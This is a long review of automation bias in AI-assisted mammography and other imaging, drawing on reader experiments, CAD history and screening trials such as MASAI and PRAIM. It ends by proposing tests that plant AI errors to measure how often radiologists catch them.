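Readers may hold on to their first opinion more firmly if they can see it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten residents in Romania to read 112 mammography examinations alone. Four weeks later, the residents reassessed the examinations with a commercial AI product while able to see their earlier answers. They changed the category in only 9.7% of readings. Their sensitivity for suspicious findings, measured against two experts' opinion, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Because no group repeated the task without AI, some of that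 improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Research on older mammography software gives more support to having radiologists read the images before they see the software's output. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite studies in which a poorly performing program did significant damage when radiologists could see its marks from the start. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers's group is testing whether AI output should appear as soon as a radiologist opens an examination or only on request. Even if reading first offers little protection, saving the radiologist's first opinion would let the hospital count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's output.

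### Stated confidence and time pressure

It is less clear how much the software's stated confidence matters. The low scores in the NHS experiment may have reassured readers, and the wrong percentages in Ankara misled junior residents. But neither group of researchers changed only the number. To isolate its effect, they would need to show the same wrong mark with a score of 55 to some readers and 95 to others.

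The advanced residents in Ankara could judge when to trust the AI's estimate. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in it was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For the junior residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

Time pressure is a plausible cause of automation bias, but none of these experiments was designed to vary it. Pesapane's team mentions it only as a possible reason why radiologists still followed some wrong recommendations when they had heat maps. The Munich readers took 136 seconds per scan with the software and 179 seconds without it, so AI can shorten readings even when nobody demands it. False alarms lengthen readings. The NHS readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. A time limit based on the unmarked cases would be too short for the marked ones.

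### When reviewers ignore correct advice

A reviewer can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which professional radiologists assessed cases with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances did.

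The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own observations.

Giving advice too little weight may sound like the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues found, but one person can do both. Suppose a radiologist moves part of the way from her own estimate towards the AI's:

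> final estimate = own estimate + weight × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

If a reviewer puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, the AI puts it at 80% and she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3, she ends at 38%. If the patient has pneumonia, she should have moved further. If not, the AI has moved her 18 points in the wrong direction. Telling her to trust AI less would reduce the harm in the second case but increase it in the first, so she needs a way to tell the two cases apart.

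A reviewer makes the independence mistake when she counts the AI's result as separate evidence even though it rests on the same finding as her own. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow makes the radiologist triple those odds. The AI's result, taken alone, would also triple them. If she treats the two as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine and reaches a probability of 50%. But if the AI's result was based on the same shadow, it adds almost no new evidence, and the probability should stay close to 25%. A reviewer who makes this mistake will feel most certain when she and the software are wrong for the same reason.

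Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. This challenges the idea of having a reviewer check the software's output. However, the conclusion rests on average diagnostic performance in one experiment, and in the MASAI trial, radiologists supported by AI detected more cancers than ordinary double reading did.

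Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), an overlapping team, Yu, Moehring and colleagues, studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI reduced the average error by about 0.5 points in the half that benefited more and increased it by about 0.4 points in the other half. Both effects are small compared with the radiologists' unaided errors, which averaged between 6 and 14 points.

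Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit, and neither did unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy seemed to predict improvement only when the researchers measured both on the same cases, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without AI. When the researchers used separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant.

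The AI's own accuracy did matter. Larger errors in its predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual findings.

This finding is consistent with the experiments in which experience protected people from wrong advice, because Yu and colleagues measured the total effect of AI, including the benefit of correct predictions. A senior radiologist might reject more of the AI's errors but benefit less from its correct answers, so that AI helps her no more than it helps a junior colleague. A hospital could not reliably predict from a radiologist's seniority or her score on an unaided test whether AI will make her better or worse.

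### How laboratory conditions bias the results

The experiments on wrong advice differ in ways that affect how far a hospital can rely on them.

| Experiment | Readers | Wrong advice | How the errors arose | Same cases assessed without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | Researchers invented them | No |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists | 8 of 30 suggestions | Researchers invented them | No |
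| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | 10 of 20 brain scans | Commercial software made them | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues | 40 radiographers, 54 students | 9 of 21 examinations | Research software made them | Yes, just before |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 cases | Commercial software made them | Yes |
| Pesapane's team, in AuntMinnieEurope | 6 radiologists | 60 of 200 examinations | Researchers altered real output | Yes |
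| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents | About half of 15 written cases | Researchers altered or generated them | No |

In all seven experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would expect from software good enough to buy, which exaggerates the total harm. Based on the inexperienced group's scores in the Cologne experiment, overall accuracy is about 62% when 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong and about 77% when 5% are.

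The frequent errors in these experiments probably make readers more likely to catch each one. People who keep seeing mistakes have a reason to become suspicious, and participants in Rainey and colleagues' study trusted the AI less at the end than at the start. A reviewer whose software has been right for months has no such warning, so she may accept a larger share of its errors than people do in the laboratory, even though she sees fewer of them.

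Simulated AI could bias the results in either direction. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct examples, which may have led readers to trust the AI more than they would trust an unfamiliar product. But readers might trust a product even more after it had worked well for years. Invented errors can also fall on easy images, while real software tends to fail on difficult ones, so these experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

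Cancer was also far more common in these experiments than in screening. It was present in 40 of the 60 cases the NHS readers saw and in half of the Milan examinations, compared with fewer than 1% of British screening images. Readers who expect to find cancer search harder and recall more women. This would make omission errors less common in the laboratory than in a clinic, where a reader may see hundreds of normal mammograms before the next cancer.

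No patient's care depended on these decisions, so readers may have searched less carefully, which would make them seem more reliant on AI than they are in practice. But real consequences could make readers more likely to go along with false alarms. Two of the nine Munich radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it.

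Readers in laboratory experiments often lack the patient's history and earlier images, which can reveal that the AI is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that such information improves radiologists' performance, so experiments without it probably overstate how often radiologists would be misled in practice.

Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. Scored against labels from a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify. On the remaining 27, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

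BI-RADS ratings have the same weakness, since experts often disagree by one category. A radiologist who accepts a suggestion one category away from the official answer may be making a reasonable judgement, yet it is counted as automation bias. This would exaggerate the effect in Cologne and Milan. It is less of a problem for the NHS experiment, where laboratory analysis of tissue or three years of follow-up established whether each woman had cancer.

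The small groups make the results less certain but do not bias them in a particular direction. The evidence on very experienced readers comes from five people in Cologne, three in Munich and two in Milan, so one unusually sceptical or trusting radiologist could change the result for a whole group.

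## Whether reviewers catch AI errors in clinical practice

Clinical studies of AI usually measure whether readers with it find more cancer, or recall fewer healthy women, than readers without it. They seldom measure how often readers correct the software. A screening programme can improve even if its readers hardly ever do so, because the software may reduce the readers' own errors.

### How good results can hide poor error-catching

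When a reader works with AI, the share of cancers they find together depends on how she treats the software's correct flags as well as its misses:

> combined sensitivity = AI sensitivity × share of correct flags accepted + AI miss rate × error-catching rate

In the MASAI trial, combined sensitivity was 80.5%. Suppose the software flagged 85% of the cancers. Very different reviewers could then have produced the same result:

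| Correct flags accepted | Error-catching rate | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 80.5% |

The reviewer in the top row almost always follows the software, while the one in the bottom row finds most of the cancers the software misses but rejects one in five of its correct flags. Combined sensitivity alone does not distinguish these two reviewers.

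Readers can miss more cancers with AI even when their overall accuracy rises. In the experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 mammography examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They judged 617 correctly with AI and 571 without it, but all of the improvement came from examinations of healthy women. They flagged 295 of the 379 cancers with AI, compared with 318 without it.

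### Computer-aided detection in the United States

American radiologists used an earlier generation of detection software on a large scale. The FDA authorised the first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, soon began paying extra for its use. Radiologists first read the mammogram unaided, then checked the spots that CAD had marked as suspicious.

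Early results were promising. In 2001, Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 screening mammograms. The radiologists found 41 cancers before they looked at the software's marks and another 8 afterwards, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists may have searched less carefully at first because they knew the marks were coming, but this design cannot show whether they did.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) analyzed 429,345 mammograms from everyday practice at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could be due to chance.

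Fenton's team also calculated the area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random woman without it. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) report in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* that it was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never cause harm, rose with CAD from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms (p = 0.09), with no matching rise in invasive cancers.

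Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The 271 radiologists in the study read 495,818 mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
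| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A group of 107 radiologists read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). They missed about 17 of every 100 cancers with CAD and about 10 without it (sensitivity of 83.3% and 89.6%). The comparison was not randomised, but differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain the gap, because the same radiologists did both.

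These studies did not count how often a radiologist overruled a wrong mark or found an unmarked cancer, but the fall in sensitivity among the 107 radiologists suggests that some came to rely on the marks. An experiment by Povyakalo and colleagues, summarised by Roy and colleagues, also suggests this. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best.

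Today's software is much more accurate than CAD was, so the same habits would do less damage. CAD's history is mainly a warning against judging software only by the extra cancers it finds. CAD looked useful by that measure, and it took many years and hundreds of thousands of mammograms to show that patients were no better off.

### Recent studies of readers with AI

The evidence for today's software is much better, and the strongest comes from MASAI. Its radiologists saw the software's overall score from the start, in their worklist and beside the image. They first read each mammogram without the software's marks on suspicious areas, then switched on any marks. The highest-scoring 1% of examinations carried an extra flag, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They always made the final decision, and could refer a difficult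 case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The full detection results appear in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | With AI support | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

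Gommers and colleagues later reported interval cancer rates that correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. But the trial met its aim of ruling out a 20% increase, and the AI group required little more than half the reading work.

Lång and colleagues write that in MASAI they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", rather than keep readers independent of the software. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them search harder. Some of the trial's success may therefore come from radiologists trusting the score, which helps when the score is right.

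The team saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate did not rise. That is good evidence about commission errors but little evidence about omission errors, which lower the recall rate if they change it at all.

The largest study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that helped readers in two ways. It tagged examinations as "normal" in the worklist, before the reader opened them, if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed an alert with the location only after the reader had judged the mammogram normal, and the reader could accept or reject the alert. If either reader flagged a woman, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists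 made the final decision.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the PRAIM study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. PRAIM was not randomised. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mostly for examinations with a "normal" tag. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Some of the authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

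Other programmes keep the AI's result from the readers until they have decided. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, the software could send an examination to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged it normal. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied a similar arrangement, with two radiologists and AI, in 15,356 women in Germany. The screening found 115 cancers, ten of which only the software had flagged. But the number of examinations going to consensus rose from 1,403 to 2,264.

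### Cancers the software missed

The PRAIM study gives the most direct count of cancers that software missed and radiologists caught in routine care. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer.

Calculating an error-catching rate from those 20 also requires the number of women whose cancer both the software and the readers missed. If there were 20 such women, the rate would be 50%, and if there were 80, it would be 20%. Eisemann and colleagues followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to record diagnoses from screening but too short to record most interval cancers.

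The control group allows a rough comparison because the software also analysed those examinations, and the radiologists read them in a viewer that did not show its results.

| Examinations the software considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

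The radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. This is consistent with the tag making readers less likely to notice a cancer, but the evidence is weak. The difference is barely larger than chance would produce. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious might also have switched to the ordinary viewer, which would have moved that cancer into the control group. And readers in the AI group sent just as many "normal" examinations to consensus as the control group did, so the tag did not simply stop them from raising concerns.

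The comparison may also understate the tag's influence, because only one of the two readers used the AI viewer for more than half the women in the AI group. The other reader, who never saw the tag, may have found some of the 20 cancers.

MASAI's interim results, which cover its first 80,000 women, have the same gap. Radiologists reading alone found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. They found another 30 among 6,351 women with scores of 8 or 9, but the software had marked suspicious areas on many of those images, so it had not clearly missed these cancers. Calculating the share of the software's misses that radiologists caught would require knowing how many interval cancers later appeared among the women with low scores.

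In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, radiologists who could not see the AI's result caught most of the cancers it missed. The software scored 13 of the 115 cancers below its threshold, and at least one of the two radiologists flagged each of them. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that the software and one average radiologist would together have found 110 or 111 cancers, compared with 102 for the software alone, so one radiologist would have caught eight or nine of the 13 misses, or about 65%. That is close to the 71% that NHS readers achieved unaided in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. AI support reduced their rate to 39%.

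Even 65% is probably too high for real practice, because it excludes every cancer that the software and both radiologists missed, and because the radiologists had not seen a reassuring score.

### Correct alerts that readers dismissed

Readers overrule the software far more often when it flags an image than when it clears one. The table shows what happened to alerts that a person had to confirm before a woman was recalled.

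| Study | Alerts | Led to recall | Cancers found | Did not lead to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,000 women: highest-scoring 1% | 490 | 189 | 136 | 301 |
| PRAIM: alerts shown after a normal reading | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 1,692 |
| Lehnen and colleagues: examinations only the software flagged | 861 | 149 | 10 | 712 |

The radiologists in the MASAI row had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false, yet they declined in 61% of cases. Hernström and colleagues see this as proof that the radiologist's final decision is important for avoiding false alarms. That is probably right for most of the 301 women, because very few women in the trial had cancer. But if even 15 of the 301 had cancer, the radiologists would have rejected one in ten of the software's correct alerts in this group.

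In PRAIM, readers rejected 1,156 alerts, and another 536 that they accepted did not lead to a recall. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the rejections were correct, and plan to follow the women for two to three years. They also say that the 204 cancers found after an accepted alert would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other reader might have flagged some of them independently. Either way, the software corrected a reader in these cases, while a reviewer is meant to correct the software.

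The best data on wrongly dismissed alerts come from a study of old mammograms, so the outcomes were already known. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 45,602 women from two NHS centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's software. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers arbitrated the cases as they normally would. They could see the software's marks, and their decision was final within the study but did not affect any patient's care.

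Over 39 months of follow-up, 723 of the women had a cancer diagnosis. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 473 of them. Afterwards, only 356 remained. The arbitrators had overruled the software on 93 women whom it had correctly wanted to recall:

- 13 whose cancer the original screening had found;
- 28 who developed an interval cancer;
- 52 whose cancer appeared at the next screening round, about three years later.

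Arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, so the arbitrators were right far more often than they were wrong. Not all of the 93 cases show a person rejecting good advice. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of those, the software had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked at the mark would have seen nothing wrong there. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly, though often alongside false marks.

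Some of the later cancers, especially among the 52 found in the next round, may also have been too small to diagnose at the time. A recall would have helped those women only if further tests had found the tumour.

The arbitrators had earlier mammograms, which the software lacked, for three-quarters of the 93 women. In about two-thirds of those cases, they said the earlier images had influenced their decision. An area that has not changed for three years usually looks harmless. Comparing images is normally good practice, but here it may have led the arbitrators to dismiss some slow-growing cancers.

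Panels also made this kind of mistake without AI. When both readers were human, arbitration in the same NHS study removed about 56 women with cancer from the recall list. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women whom a panel had discussed and cleared were more likely to develop an interval cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. AI makes the problem bigger by sending more cases to arbitration. At one of the two NHS centres, the number rose from 891 to 2,158.

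Readers may also be more suspicious of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed second readers the marks of a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI product. The second readers were about twice as likely to correct a mistake if it came from the AI. Most of those corrections removed false alarms. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings.

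### Why the rate is hard to measure

Software misses are so uncommon that even a large programme needs a long time to collect enough of them. To measure an error-catching rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, it would need roughly 96 misses:

> 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

At 16 misses per 10,000 women, the figure used earlier, that means screening 60,000 women. A reviewer who reads 5,000 cases a year would see about eight misses a year and need 12 years. If the software missed only six cancers per 10,000 women, she would need 32 years. Clinical data are therefore enough to assess a whole programme, but not an individual reviewer.

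Researchers must also decide which cancers to count. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares six studies of how often software makes errors in breast screening. Two counted only cancers found at screening, and the others also counted interval cancers diagnosed in the following 12 or 24 months. The error-catching rate is 100% by definition if researchers count only cancers that people found at screening, because a person caught every cancer in the data that the software missed.

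Adding interval cancers is difficult for a different reason, because many of them were not visible earlier. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82, which it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing. Radiologists who look back also know that the woman had cancer, so they may see signs that a colleague could not reasonably have noticed at the time.

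Most programmes do not record the reader's opinion before she sees the AI's result. PRAIM captured it only for alerts, which appeared after the reader had judged the mammogram normal. Readers saw the "normal" tags before making a judgement. In MASAI, readers knew the AI's score from the start, and the software did not analyse the control group's mammograms during the trial, so it does not allow even the rough comparison that PRAIM does.

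Incident reports do not show whether reviewers catch AI errors either. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA about medical devices that use machine learning. About 82% involved problems with the data that went into the device. Only 7% involved the way people used it, although those were about four times as likely to describe harm. A reviewer's omission error can appear in such a database only if somebody discovers the cancer, looks up what the software showed months or years earlier and connects the two.

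### Whether the rate matters if patients do better

Patients have good reason to care more about how many cancers are missed than about whether the radiologist or the software missed them. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers with no more false alarms. It would be unreasonable to reject a system with that result because radiologists might be poor at correcting the software. Training them to be more sceptical could even do harm, since they might dismiss more of its correct alerts.

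PRAIM also suggests that checking the software's negative results adds little. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The advantage in cancer detection over ordinary double reading shrank only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls fell by 15%. At an average of 39 seconds each, two readings of all 154,891 examinations would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Radiologists might save more lives by using that time to do biopsies sooner.

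But this calculation covers only the check as radiologists performed it. If the tags led them to overlook cancers they would otherwise have seen, a better check would have found more than 20. A hospital therefore cannot use these figures to decide whether to abolish the check or improve it.

Cancers also differ in how dangerous they are. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, a more aggressive type. With the software in place of one radiologist, ten more cancers would have been found and four or five others missed, which is a smaller benefit if the missed ones are more likely to kill. But these numbers are very small, and the MASAI results suggest the opposite, with 16 triple-negative cancers found with AI support and 6 without it.

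The strongest reason to measure error-catching is that software can get worse. The reviewers in the earlier example all reach a combined sensitivity of 80.5%, so a trial conducted while the software was working well would rate them equally. Suppose a new X-ray machine then produces slightly different images, and the software's own sensitivity drops from 85% to 70%. If the reviewers' habits stay the same, combined sensitivity falls to 67% for the reviewer who catches 4% of the software's misses but stays at about 81% for the one who catches 83%.

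In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers installed Google's software at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect anyone's care. Its scores on new mammograms differed enough from those on the older ones that they had to reset its threshold. The researchers were looking for this kind of problem, but a busy hospital might not notice it until its recall rate changed or interval cancers began to appear.

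However, the share of AI errors that reviewers catch can fall without the reviewers getting worse. In the Norwegian study, the newer version of the software did better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not on interval cancers. An update like that removes the misses that reviewers catch most easily and leaves the hard ones. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of the software's errors, even though fewer women had a cancer missed.

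## Testing whether a reviewer can catch AI errors

Everyday practice produces too few AI mistakes to show how often one reviewer catches them. A test can supply the mistakes instead, as the laboratory experiments did. Existing courses and examinations cover reading images unaided and knowing how AI works, but a radiologist can do both and still fail to recognise a wrong AI result.

### What existing courses and examinations cover

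In 2025, four American societies of radiologists, medical physicists and imaging informatics specialists (the AAPM, ACR, RSNA and SIIM) agreed on what people who work with imaging AI should know. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) sets out separate lists for users, buyers, developers and the doctors who advise developers. Users should know what the FDA has authorised the product to do, that a new scanner or a different group of patients can suddenly make it less accurate, and whom to contact if that happens.

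The syllabus includes AI's "distinctly non-human failure modes" so that users can learn to guard against automation bias. But it is only a list of topics, with no teaching method or test, so a hospital could cover all of it in lectures.

*Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology* (Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert, 2021) examined 100 AI training programmes for radiologists from 2019 and early 2020 and found that 80% were short, stand-alone sessions. A later review, *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, found that most studies of AI teaching still concerned basic concepts such as neural networks, ethics and governance. Professional societies also offer certificates, such as the Radiological Society of North America's Imaging AI Certificate, but these mainly show that someone has completed a course.

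Since 2021, the UK radiology curriculum has expected trainees to be able to appraise AI critically. No postgraduate examination or appraisal checks whether they can, according to *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025). The Royal College of Radiologists runs an optional AI course, which participants pay for themselves. Supervisors are often still learning about AI too, and may not feel able to judge a trainee's competence.

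American board examinations do not test the clinical use of AI either. The American Board of Radiology's *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* explains that practice varies so much between hospitals that the board "cannot reasonably determine a standard level of knowledge and skill". The board expects to add the subject once AI becomes a normal part of good practice. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, August 2026) says that the board's recent review of AI concentrated on its own certification work and excluded major changes in clinical practice.

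| Course or examination | Reading images unaided | Knowing how AI works | Recognising a wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERFORMS, for UK breast screening | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| UK radiology fellowship examination | Tested | In the curriculum but not tested | Not tested |
| American Board of Radiology examinations | Tested | No questions on clinical use | Not tested |
| Four-society syllabus | Not covered | Topics listed, no test | Automation bias mentioned, no test |
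| German lung screening test after a shortfall in volume | Tested | Not tested | Tested only if the software happens to be wrong on some cases |

No licensing examination or hospital test appears to deliberately include AI errors, though a hospital could run such a test without publishing it. The German test comes closest, because radiologists read 50 cases without software and then with it, but the rules do not require any of the software's results to be wrong.

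Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues suggest that the British fellowship examination could eventually include AI-assisted X-rays on which the AI is wrong. A national examination would have to choose one product, which would favour candidates who had already used it. A hospital could test its radiologists on the software it uses, which would avoid both this problem and the American board's objection about varying practice.

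### How an error-catching test would work

A hospital or screening programme could run the test in four steps:

1. The organisers choose old cases with known outcomes, including some on which the software was wrong.
2. The reader interprets every case without AI and records her answers.
3. Several weeks later, she reads the same cases with the software's output, right or wrong, on the screen.
4. The organisers compare both sets of answers with the known outcomes and with the software's output.

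Half the readers should do the AI session first. Otherwise, the organisers could mistake the effect of seeing a case twice for an effect of the software.

The unaided answers help explain why a reader missed an error. Suppose two radiologists each catch five of the software's ten errors. One got only five of the ten cases right without AI, so she probably needs more reading practice. The other got nine right without AI, so the software appears to have led her to get four wrong. More practice might not help her, but the hospital could try showing her the software's output later in the reading.

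Researchers have used a similar comparison in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with AI. The researchers counted automation bias only when a participant changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

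*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the rate of such cases at about 7%. The pathologists also tended to resist suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, even when the AI was right. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A test with no time limit could therefore make reviewers look safer than they are in a busy department.

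The organisers need to score separately how often the reader corrects the AI's errors and how often she accepts its correct results. If they scored only the correction of errors, a reader could get full marks by reversing every AI result. The last column of this table shows how four invented reviewers would do in practice if the AI were wrong in 5% of cases.

| Reviewer | AI errors corrected | Correct AI results accepted | Right answers in practice |
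|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Often suspicious | 80% | 90% | 89.5% |
| Selective | 60% | 98% | 96.1% |

The suspicious reviewer corrects more errors than the selective one, but she makes more mistakes overall than someone who accepts everything. Correct results are so common that rejecting even a few of them can outweigh the benefit of catching errors:

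> gain over accepting everything = AI error rate × error-catching rate − (1 − AI error rate) × share of correct results rejected

If the AI gets 5% of results wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors does better than automatic acceptance only if she rejects fewer than about 3.2% of the correct results.

This calculation treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad, which no screening programme would do. A programme might prefer the suspicious reviewer if most of the errors she corrected were missed cancers. The test should therefore score missed cancers and unnecessary recalls separately. It also needs many healthy women to whom the software correctly gave low scores, because a reviewer who recalled everyone would catch every cancer the software missed.

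Counting how often reviewers override the AI can't replace these scores, because an override can be wrong. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, only 30% of the radiologists' disagreements with the AI led to the right answer. A hospital that treated every override as a sign of careful review would also have credited the 70% that didn't.

An overall tally can also hide a weakness. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments of ear images by doctors who gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a large net improvement. But in 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct diagnosis, so bad advice cannot explain those changes.

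In the other 13, the doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI's output contradicted. They kept such a diagnosis at most 33 times, so they gave up at least 28% of them. AI clearly helped these doctors overall, but they were much less reliable as a check on its errors.

### How many errors a test needs

A short test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's error-catching rate. If she catches five of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. This range is a 95% confidence interval from Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual formula. When a reviewer catches exactly half of *n* errors, it simplifies to:

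> 50% ± 98% ÷ √(n + 3.84)

The table compares tests of different lengths with ordinary work in which the software makes one error per 100 cases.

| Errors in the test | Plausible true rate if she catches half | Ordinary readings with as many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 2,000 |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 5,000 |
| 96 | 40% to 60% | 9,600 |

An English breast screening reader would need almost two years to reach 9,600 readings at their programme's minimum volume, and an American radiologist would need 20 years at theirs. The wait is much shorter when the software makes more mistakes. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues cite a British study of stroke software with a 9% error rate. At that rate, about 1,070 scans would contain 96 errors.

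Even a reviewer who catches all ten errors in a test might miss more than a quarter of the software's errors in the long run. The same method gives a range of 72% to 100% for the share they would catch.

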